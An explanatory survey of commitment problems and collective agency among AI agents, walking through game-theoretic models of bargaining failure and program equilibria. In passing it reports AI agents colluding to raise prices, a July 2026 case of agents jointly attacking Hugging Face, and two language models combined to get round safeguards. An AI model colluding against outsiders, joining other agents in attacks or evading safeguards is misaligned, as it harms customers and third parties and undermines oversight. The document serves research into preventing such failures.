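# Commitment problems and collective agency among interacting AI systems

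## The basic ideas of commitment and collective agency

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit everyone but fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it later. A group shows collective agency when treating it as one agent with its own goals explains its behaviour well. Both ideas are older than the AI systems researchers now apply them to. The work on commitment comes first below, followed by the work on collective agency, each in chronological order.

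An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. In recent work, agents are usually large language models (systems that learn from text to produce text) with access to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Australian government commissioned, has a similar definition and adds that people specify the goals. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the same two terms in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and concede that agents cannot always be clearly distinguished from other AI systems.

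Agents with different principals increasingly meet in shared codebases and markets. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that agents work together efficiently as long as one can use another like a tool, with a defined input and output. They have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals, and promises matter most among such peers.

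### A promise in the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard example of a promise that achieves nothing is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms each run an agent that uses the same web service, and the service slows down under load. Each agent can hold back its requests, which counts as cooperating, or flood the service, which counts as defecting. Each number below is a payoff, a measure of how good an outcome is for one party, here the agent's principal. The first number in each cell is for agent A's principal and the second is for agent B's.

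| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1. That pair of choices is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. An agent that switched to cooperating would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is better for both, but it is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Each agent works correctly and serves its own principal faithfully, yet both principals do worse than they would under mutual cooperation. This is one reason Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its principal is not enough for safety.

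If the agents can talk first, A can promise to cooperate, but the promise doesn't change the payoffs. B's best reply is to defect whether or not it believes A, and if it does believe A, it expects to collect 5. A still does better by defecting, which earns it 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. A therefore breaks its promise, and B can predict this. B also learns nothing about A's intentions from the promise, since an agent that planned to defect would make the same one.

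Commitment problems arise from agents' payoffs rather than from difficulty communicating. When agents have identical interests, one can coordinate the group by announcing what it will do, because it has no reason to lie and the others have no reason not to follow.

Two arguments suggest that the agents might cooperate anyway. One is that they may meet repeatedly. Suppose that after each round they meet again with probability *p*, and that each will defect forever once the other has defected. Cooperating throughout has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − *p*), while defecting now has an expected payoff of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so cooperation is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. This argument works for parties that expect to be around for a while, but a deployer can create and delete software agents at almost no cost. Partly for that reason, Hammond and colleagues expect such agents to enjoy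 little trust by default.

The other argument applies only to agents that resemble each other, such as two copies of one model. Each might reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983, and philosophers defend a general version of it as evidential decision theory. If A thinks the two choices will match with probability *m*, its expected payoff is 3*m* from cooperating and 5 − 4*m* from defecting, so cooperating is better when *m* exceeds 5/7, about 71%. Critics reply that A's choice does not cause B's, so A still gains by defecting whatever B does. Even someone who accepts the argument can rely on it only when the two agents are very alike, and agents from rival firms may not be.

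### Binding oneself

The agents lack a way to change the payoffs. A party makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment device is anything that binds the party in this way, such as a contract, a deposit, or program code that nobody can alter.

Suppose each agent deposits 3 with a third party and loses it by defecting. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector yields 1 − 3 = −2, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Each agent therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any deposit above 2 has this effect. With a deposit of 1.5, an agent that expects the other to cooperate still does better by defecting, which yields 3.5.

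The effect of a commitment depends on who is bound and to what. If only A commits, and it commits to cooperating whatever B does, B defects and gets 5. Hammond and colleagues give a non-AI example of a generous commitment that others could exploit, Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer, which some have blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy. A conditional commitment works better. If A commits to copying B's move and B moves first, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

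B will cooperate only if it believes that A has bound itself. A commitment is credible if the other parties believe it will be kept. Suppose B thinks the device works with probability *q*, and that if it doesn't work, A will defect whatever B does. Cooperating is worth 3*q* to B and defecting is worth 1, so B cooperates only if *q* is above one third. Even a perfectly sound device may achieve nothing if B cannot inspect it. The result is a bargaining failure, in which the parties end in conflict or without a deal even though some deal would have been better for all of them.

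AI systems might be better than people at making some commitments. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a system could bind itself to erase private information that another party has shown it, while a person or a company cannot reliably forget at will. Agents might also serve as commitment devices for their principals by carrying out instructions with complicated conditions that would be hard to write into a contract.

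Hammond and colleagues nonetheless call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful applications. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A victim who doubts that the criminal will restore the files has little reason to pay, so a criminal who could credibly commit to restoring them would earn more. The device that lets two honest firms share a web service would work just as well for this criminal. The power to commit generally helps whoever has it, if used with care, so people have a motive to build it into agents whether or not others benefit.

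### The 2025 taxonomy

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025, is the usual starting point for studying commitment problems and collective agency because it places both in one scheme. The scheme distinguishes three failure modes according to what goals the agents have and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (pull over to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are old and the set-up is artificial, but it isolates miscoordination because both drivers had the same goal of letting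 the vehicle through.

Conflict, in the report's broad sense, is any outcome among agents with differing goals where another outcome would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. War is one example, and the pair of 1s in the table above is another. A more everyday example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason to oppose. Petrol stations in Germany began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, and studies that Hammond and colleagues cite found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The case shows that software can push prices up, but those algorithms were far simpler than today's agents, so it doesn't show how a language model would behave in the same position.

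Better communication and reasoning should reduce miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse results because the agents' aims diverge from the outcome that people want.

Next to the failure modes stand seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of them:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others do not;
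- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training and competition favour undesirable traits;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to each other enter feedback loops;
- commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, the report's name for collective agency;
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks and weaknesses that exist only because there are many agents.

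The factors overlap and combine. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk on the then-unfinished report, Hammond (2023) described a conflict that starts from private information, escalates through destabilising dynamics and continues because neither side can credibly commit to a truce. The taxonomy was mostly a forecast. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

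### One termite and the mound

The report's main example of collective agency is a termite colony, which can build a mound although a single termite cannot. Assuming that the colony wants a mound also predicts its behavior quite well, but it doesn't help much to describe a single termite as wanting one. A group of AI agents could in principle acquire collective capabilities without collective goals, or the reverse.

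Hammond and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. Separate systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. Moderation bots on a social network might together steer users' political views, although each bot has instructions only to raise engagement or filter out unwanted posts.

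This notion of a goal deliberately requires only that the description predicts behaviour, not that the group has a leader, a shared plan or inner experience. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) have since put that test into mathematical form in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. People already talk this way about companies and countries, and have begun to do so about swarms, which are groups of many AI agents that share information and work towards a common end without a fixed central command. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compared a swarm to a bee colony and suggested that the colony may be better viewed as having a single mind.

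Of the seven risk factors in the 2025 report, collective agency was the only one without its own case study. The report mentions simple robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central coordination. It gives no known example among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models, and none that posed an obvious risk. This is a little inconsistent with its overview of case studies, which lists emergent agency as a factor both for the German petrol stations and for an experiment in which a user combined two language models to get round the safeguards of each. Elsewhere, the report cites that experiment as a mere accumulation of abilities, as opposed to something new at the level of the group. There were evidently candidates for collective agency, but no settled way to decide whether they counted. The report also predates July 2026, when OpenAI agents jointly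 attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes.

### Where the two ideas meet

Agents that can bind themselves to each other can act as one. In the example of the two agents with deposits, the total payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. The agents choose the largest total every time, so an observer who sees only their behaviour could predict it by imagining a single agent whose goal is to maximise that total. Neither agent has that goal; each cooperates to avoid losing its deposit, and both would go back to flooding the service if the deposits lapsed. Treating them as a single agent may therefore work for prediction, but only while the deposits are in place.

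Whether such unity is desirable depends on who else it affects. If the two agents are sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high, and the payoffs are unchanged, then the same deposits sustain a cartel at the customers' expense.

Collective agency also complicates commitment, because if a group acts as one, it is unclear whose promise binds it. Suppose a buyer's agents agree a price with a supplier, and one of them later launches another agent, which places the order on different terms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the conditions that make this plausible: agents can authorise or create further agents, agents that receive a request tend to assume that someone has sanctioned it, and often no single record shows everything that happened.

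The law offers limited help so far. Hammond and colleagues point out that it will often be unclear who, if anyone, is liable for harm from even one agent, since neither its developer nor its user may have intended or had reason to expect the harm. Once courts can answer that, the existing doctrine of joint and several liability, which lets a claimant recover the full loss from any one of those responsible, could help with harm from several agents. Deposits raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A deposit restrains only the party that stands to lose it, so a group member that has put down nothing can still defect and collect its 5.

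## Why rational parties fail to reach a deal, 1960 to 2006

The prisoner's dilemma gives each agent two moves and no chance to bargain, but in most disputes a party can propose any split, reject the reply and propose another. Economists and political scientists have long asked why parties who can bargain freely still end up in strikes, lawsuits and wars. They worked out their main answers between 1960 and 2006, mostly with states in mind, and researchers later applied those answers to AI.

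### Giving up options to gain strength

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) examines who gets the better part of a deal. He considers a buyer and a seller who would both accept any price within some range. Each would rather concede than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other, so nothing in the situation itself fixes the price. He argues that a bargainer can fix the price by eliminating some of its own options.

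Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If he just announces that he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. He could instead make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who sees the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

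Schelling also saw how such a bet could fail. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A commitment made by contract is therefore weak if the other side can easily reach the third party and the third party is willing to deal.

Another of Schelling's devices is to send an agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change, and to let the other side see those instructions. He was thinking of messengers and of officials bound by a legislature. A program with fixed, visible code would fit his description better than most messengers, but an agent whose owner can secretly edit its instructions would not fit it.

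Schelling first published the argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He writes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The tactic mainly shifts value from one party to the other, but it can also prevent a deal. If the seller has already bound himself to $19,000 when the buyer makes his bet, there is no sale. Later research on races to commit studies this danger.

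### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational parties ever fail to reach a deal. Fighting wastes resources, so both sides could do better by agreeing beforehand on the split they expect fighting to produce. The same reasoning applies to any way of settling a dispute that wastes resources, including, as Fearon notes, lawsuits.

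Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the fight costs each side 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width of 20 is the combined cost of the fight. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

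The result rules out some popular explanations of war. A's expected gain from fighting doesn't explain war by itself, since A would gain more from a share of 60. Nor does the lack of a world government to stop states from attacking each other, because states could still accept a better deal without one. Fearon argued that an explanation has to show what prevents the parties from finding a deal within the range or from keeping to it. He considered three candidates: private information that parties have reason to misstate, commitment problems, and indivisible stakes.

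Fearon's result assumes that the parties don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that each acts as a single rational actor. He deliberately left out wars in which leaders get the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. That omission matters for AI agents, which always act for someone else. An agent rewarded for winning disputes but not penalized for the losses that fighting causes could fight when its principal would rather settle.

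### Private information

In the same example, with a prize of 100 and a 0.6 chance that A wins, suppose fighting costs B either 10 or 30 and only B knows which. A makes one final demand. B accepts any demand up to 70 if its cost is 10, and up to 90 if its cost is 30. A can therefore be sure of getting 70. But if A thinks there is a 75% chance that B's cost is 30, and A would get 50 from a fight, then demanding 90 has an expected value of 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80. So A demands 90 and accepts a 25% risk of a fight. If they fight, A gets 50 instead of the 70 it could have had, and B gets 30, the same as if it had accepted a demand of 70.

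If A asked B what its cost is, B would answer "10" whether or not this was true, because A would lower its demand from 90 to 70 if it believed that answer. A would therefore learn nothing by asking. Fearon proved more generally that if making an announcement does not itself reduce B's payoff, the announcement changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least as long as A does not choose its demands at random. Lack of information therefore does not explain the fight unless B also has a reason to misstate what it knows.

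B can make itself believed by doing something it would not want to do if its cost were really 30. States mobilise troops, for example, or make public threats that would embarrass their leaders if they backed down. But the actions that best separate determined states from bluffers often make war more likely.

Some information also loses its value once the other side has it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan. It could not persuade Russia by announcing that its army was strong, because Russia had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining the plan might have ruined it.

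It is less clear how much real conflict private information explains. If hidden military strength were often decisive, leaders in a crisis should take an opponent's toughness as evidence that they are less likely to win, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He suggested that differing estimates might owe more to leaders' limited ability to work through a complicated problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, added that private information explains long wars poorly, since the two sides learn about each other as they fight. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell also noted that Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain about Hitler's aims, although the theory predicts that more certainty makes a deal easier.

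### Promises that a stronger party would break

A commitment problem can cause a fight even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose there is a prize of 100 in each of two periods. A fight in the first period decides both prizes, and a fight in either period reduces each side's payoff by 10. Side A's chance of winning a fight rises from 0.4 in the first period to 0.9 in the second. Side A makes the offers in the second period.

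If B fights now, it expects 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole prize, 100, in the first period. In the second period B could expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting, so it will accept an offer of nothing. B therefore gets at most 100 by waiting, so it fights now.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fight in the first period | 70 | 110 |
| Peace, with no binding promise | 100 | 100 |
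| Peace, with a binding promise of 10 later | 90 | 110 |

A would willingly promise B 10 in the second period. That would raise B's payoff to 110, so B would no longer gain by fighting, and leave A with 90 instead of 70. With slightly more than 10, B would strictly prefer peace. But once A is strong it has no reason to pay, and B knows this in advance. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem between states, where both sides would welcome a guarantee from the rising power but know it would be worthless.

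Fearon stresses that B fears the peace terms it would have to accept, not a later attack. The problem doesn't depend on A being greedy or unpredictable, and each side understands the other perfectly.

In Fearon's model, a rising party can have an incentive to limit its own new strength instead of making a promise. If A held its second-period chance of winning down to 0.8, B could expect 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from fighting then, and A would have to offer it that much. The payoffs would be the same 90 and 110 as under the binding promise, and nobody would have to enforce a payment. But A would need to show B that its chance could not exceed 0.8.

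The outcome in the example also depends on who makes the offers. If B made them in period two, it could keep 20 and leave A the 80 that A could get by fighting. Waiting would then be worth up to 120 to B, and the two sides could avoid the fight. Powell found that fighting occurs whoever makes the offers if the rising party's payoff from fighting increases between the periods by more than the surplus. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could get by fighting now. In the example, A's payoff from fighting rises by 10, from 70 to 80, while the surplus is 200 − 70 − 110 = 20, so the condition fails. If A's initial chance of winning were 0.3 instead of 0.4, its payoff from fighting would rise by 30, from 50 to 80, and the surplus would still be 20. B would get 130 by fighting now and at most 120 by waiting, so it would fight whoever made the offers.

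In Powell's version with infinitely many periods, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake. When the parties are very patient, war follows if the rising party's chance of winning jumps by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) in one period. If fighting destroys a tenth of the value, a jump of about 11 percentage points is enough to cause war. If it destroys half, even a jump from certain defeat to certain victory is not enough. The more a war would destroy, the more surplus the parties can share by avoiding it, so a peaceful deal can survive a larger shift in power.

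Powell showed that two other problems in Fearon's article have the same source. One is the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. In the one-prize example, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A then needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 45, so no split of the 100 satisfies both. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often this large, and thought that they more commonly narrow the range of acceptable deals and so make other problems worse. For Powell, a side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

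The other problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the advantage to press for more. Powell, drawing on Fearon's later work, explains that if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the sides can keep adjusting the terms instead of fighting. War becomes likely when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly.

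Powell also described a commitment problem that can arise without a shift in power. Keeping up a deterrent costs money every year, and if the total exceeds the expected cost of a war, a side may prefer to fight and eliminate the threat. Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he considered what it would cost to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that the theory was incomplete. A commitment problem may explain why a war starts, but if the promise still can't be trusted after the first battle, it's unclear why the sides ever make peace before one of them is destroyed. This criticism seems right for the simple models, where a fight settles everything at once. It also applies to the example above, which assumes that a fight in the first period decides both prizes for good.

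### Stakes that nobody can divide

If only one prince can sit on a throne, there may be no split in the range between 50 and 70. Fearon accepted this as a logically possible cause of war but doubted its importance, because states can usually pay each other or link one issue to another. Mafia families have also used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose that nobody can divide the prize of 100 in the original example. The sides could draw lots for it, giving A a 0.6 chance of winning. A's expected payoff is then 60, compared with 50 from fighting, and B's is 40, compared with 30, so both prefer the lottery. But the loser of the draw gets nothing and could still expect 50 (if it is A) or 30 (if it is B) from starting a fight. The deal fails because neither side can commit to accepting a loss. Powell therefore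 counts two explanations for fighting between rational parties, private information and commitment problems, instead of Fearon's three.

### What changes when the parties are AI agents

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, brought these ideas to the study of transformative AI systems, meaning systems powerful enough to alter the long-run course of civilisation. It seeks technical and governance measures to prevent conflict between such systems, and draws on international relations, game theory and machine learning. The Center has since pointed readers to an update from March 2021 and to its plans for empirical work as of June 2024. Because the agenda does not report experiments, what follows is mostly reasoning from the models above, and experiments could overturn it.

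Indivisible stakes look like the easiest obstacle for software to reduce. Schelling gives the example of two neighbours who each think a scout troop is worth 8 hours a week of their time, while running it would take one person 10 hours. The troop is worth 16 hours to them together, but they may never get it, because neighbours have no customary way of paying each other for this. Agents with payment accounts could compensate each other in small sums, or run a lottery in a fraction of a second. A third party could address Powell's objection to lotteries by holding the prize and releasing it to the winner, provided the loser had no other way to seize it.

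Software might also reduce private information, though less completely. Two agents could each give their lowest acceptable terms to a neutral program that revealed only whether a deal was possible. But an agent can give the program a false figure as easily as it can give one to its opponent, and for the same reason. A system that can inspect a secret and then reliably erase it, as in the example from Hammond and colleagues, would let one side prove its strength without giving away its plan. Such a system would have removed one of Japan's two difficulties in 1904. But many relevant facts, such as how long a firm can afford a lawsuit, lie outside the software, so inspecting the agent won't reveal them. Technical verification, which a later section covers, also faces difficulties of its own with language models.

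Sudden shifts in power may well become a worse problem with AI agents. A country usually needs years to build up an army, so its rivals have time to renegotiate. A company can replace the model behind its agent in a day, or run many more copies of it, and a rival may learn of this only afterwards. Suppose a firm's agent expects a competitor's next model to be far better at finding weaknesses in contracts or computer systems. Like B in the first period of the example, the agent then has a reason to sue, attack or lock in customers now, even if the competitor sincerely offers generous terms for later.

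Some things that AI agents might bargain over, such as computing capacity and passwords that open further systems, are also sources of power, as Stalin's islands were. An agent can hand over computing capacity in small amounts and adjust the terms as it goes, which should make a deal easier, according to the models. A password is more like the mountain pass, because it gives full access or none.

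Peace is easier for commercial agents than for states, because no court can force a great power to keep its word. In the example, two companies could have solved the problem by putting A's promise of 10 into an enforceable contract. The comparison with war is closest where the law is slow or unclear about who is liable, where the parties are in different countries, or where the agents belong to governments. Even under a good legal system, the parties have to foresee the shift in power and have a contract in place before it happens.

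## Programs that read each other's code, from 1984

Starting in 1984, several researchers independently worked out what happens when each side in a dispute sends a program with fixed, readable code instead of Schelling's messenger.

In a program game, each party submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then outputs a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither party could raise its payoff by submitting a different program while the other party's program stayed the same. The payoffs here are those of the web-service example: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one side defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

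In this game A's program can react to what B's program would do, so a program that defects may cause the other to defect too. The conditional commitment described earlier, in which A copies B, worked only if B moved first, but programs that read each other can both commit conditionally at the same time. The theory assumes that the displayed code is the code that will run and that a reader can understand it. The second assumption does not hold for a neural network, whose code includes millions of numbers that a reader cannot interpret.

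*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with first showing that programs that read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Ariel Rubinstein described the same solution in 1998, as did Moshe Tennenholtz in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which named the idea. In 2010 Adam Kalai and three co-authors extended it to conditional commitments in general. A country's constitution can work similarly, since outsiders can read it and the government cannot easily depart from it.

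### Cooperating only with a copy

The program in these early papers cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both parties submit it, each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so neither side gains by switching.

The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. An extra space in one of them, or a harmless rewording such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", makes both programs defect. Two firms that talk beforehand can agree on a text, but firms that write large programs separately, perhaps years apart, will hardly ever produce the same one.

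Looser comparisons of code are easy to fool. In episode 49 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner included the words other programs looked for but defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced this program to the literature.

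It isn't obvious what two copies of the program will do, because each seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this. Let S be the sentence "this program cooperates with its copy".

1. If a proof of S exists, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes S true.
2. That follows from the program's text alone, so the formal system in which the program searches can itself prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
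3. Löb's theorem says that a system which can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence.
4. A proof of S therefore exists, and both copies find it and cooperate.

The second step needs justification because a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can do so for S only because of how the program works.

A search through all possible proofs might never end, so the program as described could not run. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still holds if each program checks only proofs up to some length, such as a million characters, provided the limit is high enough. The two programs can have different limits. If the proof system proves only true statements, the program also never cooperates with a defector.

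Löb's theorem applies in the same way regardless of which move is better. The mirror-image program defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. The same four steps show that two copies of it defect, even though it sounds more generous.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when the original program meets its mirror image. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. The original never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the mirror image cooperates. The original gets 5 and the seemingly generous mirror image gets 0. Lean, a system that mechanically verifies proofs, confirmed the result, and language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code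 involved.

Such proofs can be feasible for small programs, but Oesterheld questions how many programs in practical use allow them. He and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about another agent. It is unclear whether Löb's argument still holds when those beliefs fall short of proof.

### Simulating the other program

A program could also simulate its opponent and copy whatever it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the resulting move.

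Suppose ε is 0.05 and B submits a program that always defects. A's program cooperates outright 5% of the time and copies the defection the other 95%. B's expected payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. When two copies of Oesterheld's program meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and every run above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

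B cannot cheat by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in the real game, because its program receives the same input in both. It could defect at random, but a program that defects half the time would get about 2.34, which is less than 3. If ε were above one third, however, a program that defected occasionally would get more than 3. This limit on ε depends on the payoffs. It is two thirds in Oesterheld's example, where a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 4.

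Each run has a 0.05 probability of ending the chain, so the chain averages 20 runs, counting the original run and 19 simulations. Lowering ε to 0.01 would reduce a defector's expected payoff to 1.04 but raise the average to 100 runs. Filan objected that this is wasteful, since the programs mostly repeat themselves. Oesterheld replied that software that recognised the pattern could pick the chain's length at random and skip the runs.

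The next table shows what a party gets by submitting each program against four opponents, with ε at 0.05 and a generous limit on proof length.

| Program submitted | Its exact copy | The same program with an extra space | One that always defects | One that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with a copy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperates on proof | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperates with probability ε, otherwise simulates and copies | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 3 |

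The last column bothers Filan because the two sturdier programs pass up a chance to get 5 from an opponent that would cooperate anyway. A variant of the proof-based program avoids this by also requiring a proof, before cooperating, that the opponent would defect against a defector. Oesterheld is less sure that passing up the 5 is a mistake, because an opponent who knows the theory might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and programs that check how the other player would have treated that cooperator.

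The two more robust programs, the proof-based one and Oesterheld's, also cooperate with each other. The proof-based program can prove that Oesterheld's will cooperate if the proof-based program does. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that Oesterheld's will cooperate, so both do. Firms choosing between these two programs would therefore not have to agree on one in advance, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. The program that accepts only exact copies cooperates with neither of them.

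### Almost any division can be an equilibrium

In game theory, a folk theorem describes the range of payoffs that equilibria can support. Under the folk theorem for program games, equilibria can support any feasible payoffs that give each party more than it could secure if the others punished it as severely as they could. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party can always secure a payoff of 1 by defecting, so nearly any outcome that is better for both than mutual defection can be an equilibrium. Kalai and his co-authors proved a similar result for two parties that can each choose whether to make a conditional commitment.

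Suppose both parties submit the same program, under which B always cooperates and A cooperates 60% of the time, but which always defects if the other side has submitted anything else. A expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, and B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B has no reason to switch, because any other program would get it at most 1. A could get almost 4.33 by cooperating only slightly more than a third of the time, which would leave B with barely more than 1.

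So the two sides still have a bargaining problem, which is now over which equilibrium to choose. A would like both to submit the program that gives A 3.8, and B would like both to submit the one that gives B 3.8. If each submits its favourite, the texts don't match and both get 1. The house sale failed in the same way when the buyer had bound himself to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000. Readable code can make a promise believable, but the parties still have to agree on which promises to make. Safe Pareto improvements, which the next section describes, are meant to reduce the loss when they fail to agree.

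A more tolerant program might accept a division that slightly favours the other side, but take back enough of the gain that the other side does not benefit from demanding it. Oesterheld suggests something like this in the interview and says the details are unsettled, including how severely a program should punish an opponent that defects 5% more often than it should.

Sturdier programs also support fewer outcomes. Oesterheld's 2018 program allows only a limited range of equilibria between two players and does not generally work for three or more. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer designed simulation-based programs that support a much wider range. They proved a folk theorem for programs that can all read the same stream of random numbers, and showed that without this shared stream, simulation cannot support every equilibrium that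 comparing program texts can.

### When one side can simulate the other

In program games, both sides can read each other's code, but in practice one side may be able to run the other's agent while its own stays hidden. Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied this case in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), where each simulation reduces the simulating player's payoff. They found that simulation can benefit both sides if the only obstacle to a deal is distrust of the simulated agent. In other games, the option to simulate leaves both worse off.

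Simulation can build trust. Suppose A can pay B in advance for some work. If B delivers, each gains 10. If B keeps the money and does nothing, A loses 10 and B gains 20. Without simulation, A refuses to pay and both get nothing. Now suppose A can first simulate B's agent, at a cost of 1, and pay only if it would deliver. Always delivering is not an equilibrium, because A would stop checking and B would then gain by cheating. In equilibrium, B delivers 90% of the time and cheats the other 10%, while A checks half the time. On average A gains 8 and B gains 10, so both do much better than without simulation.

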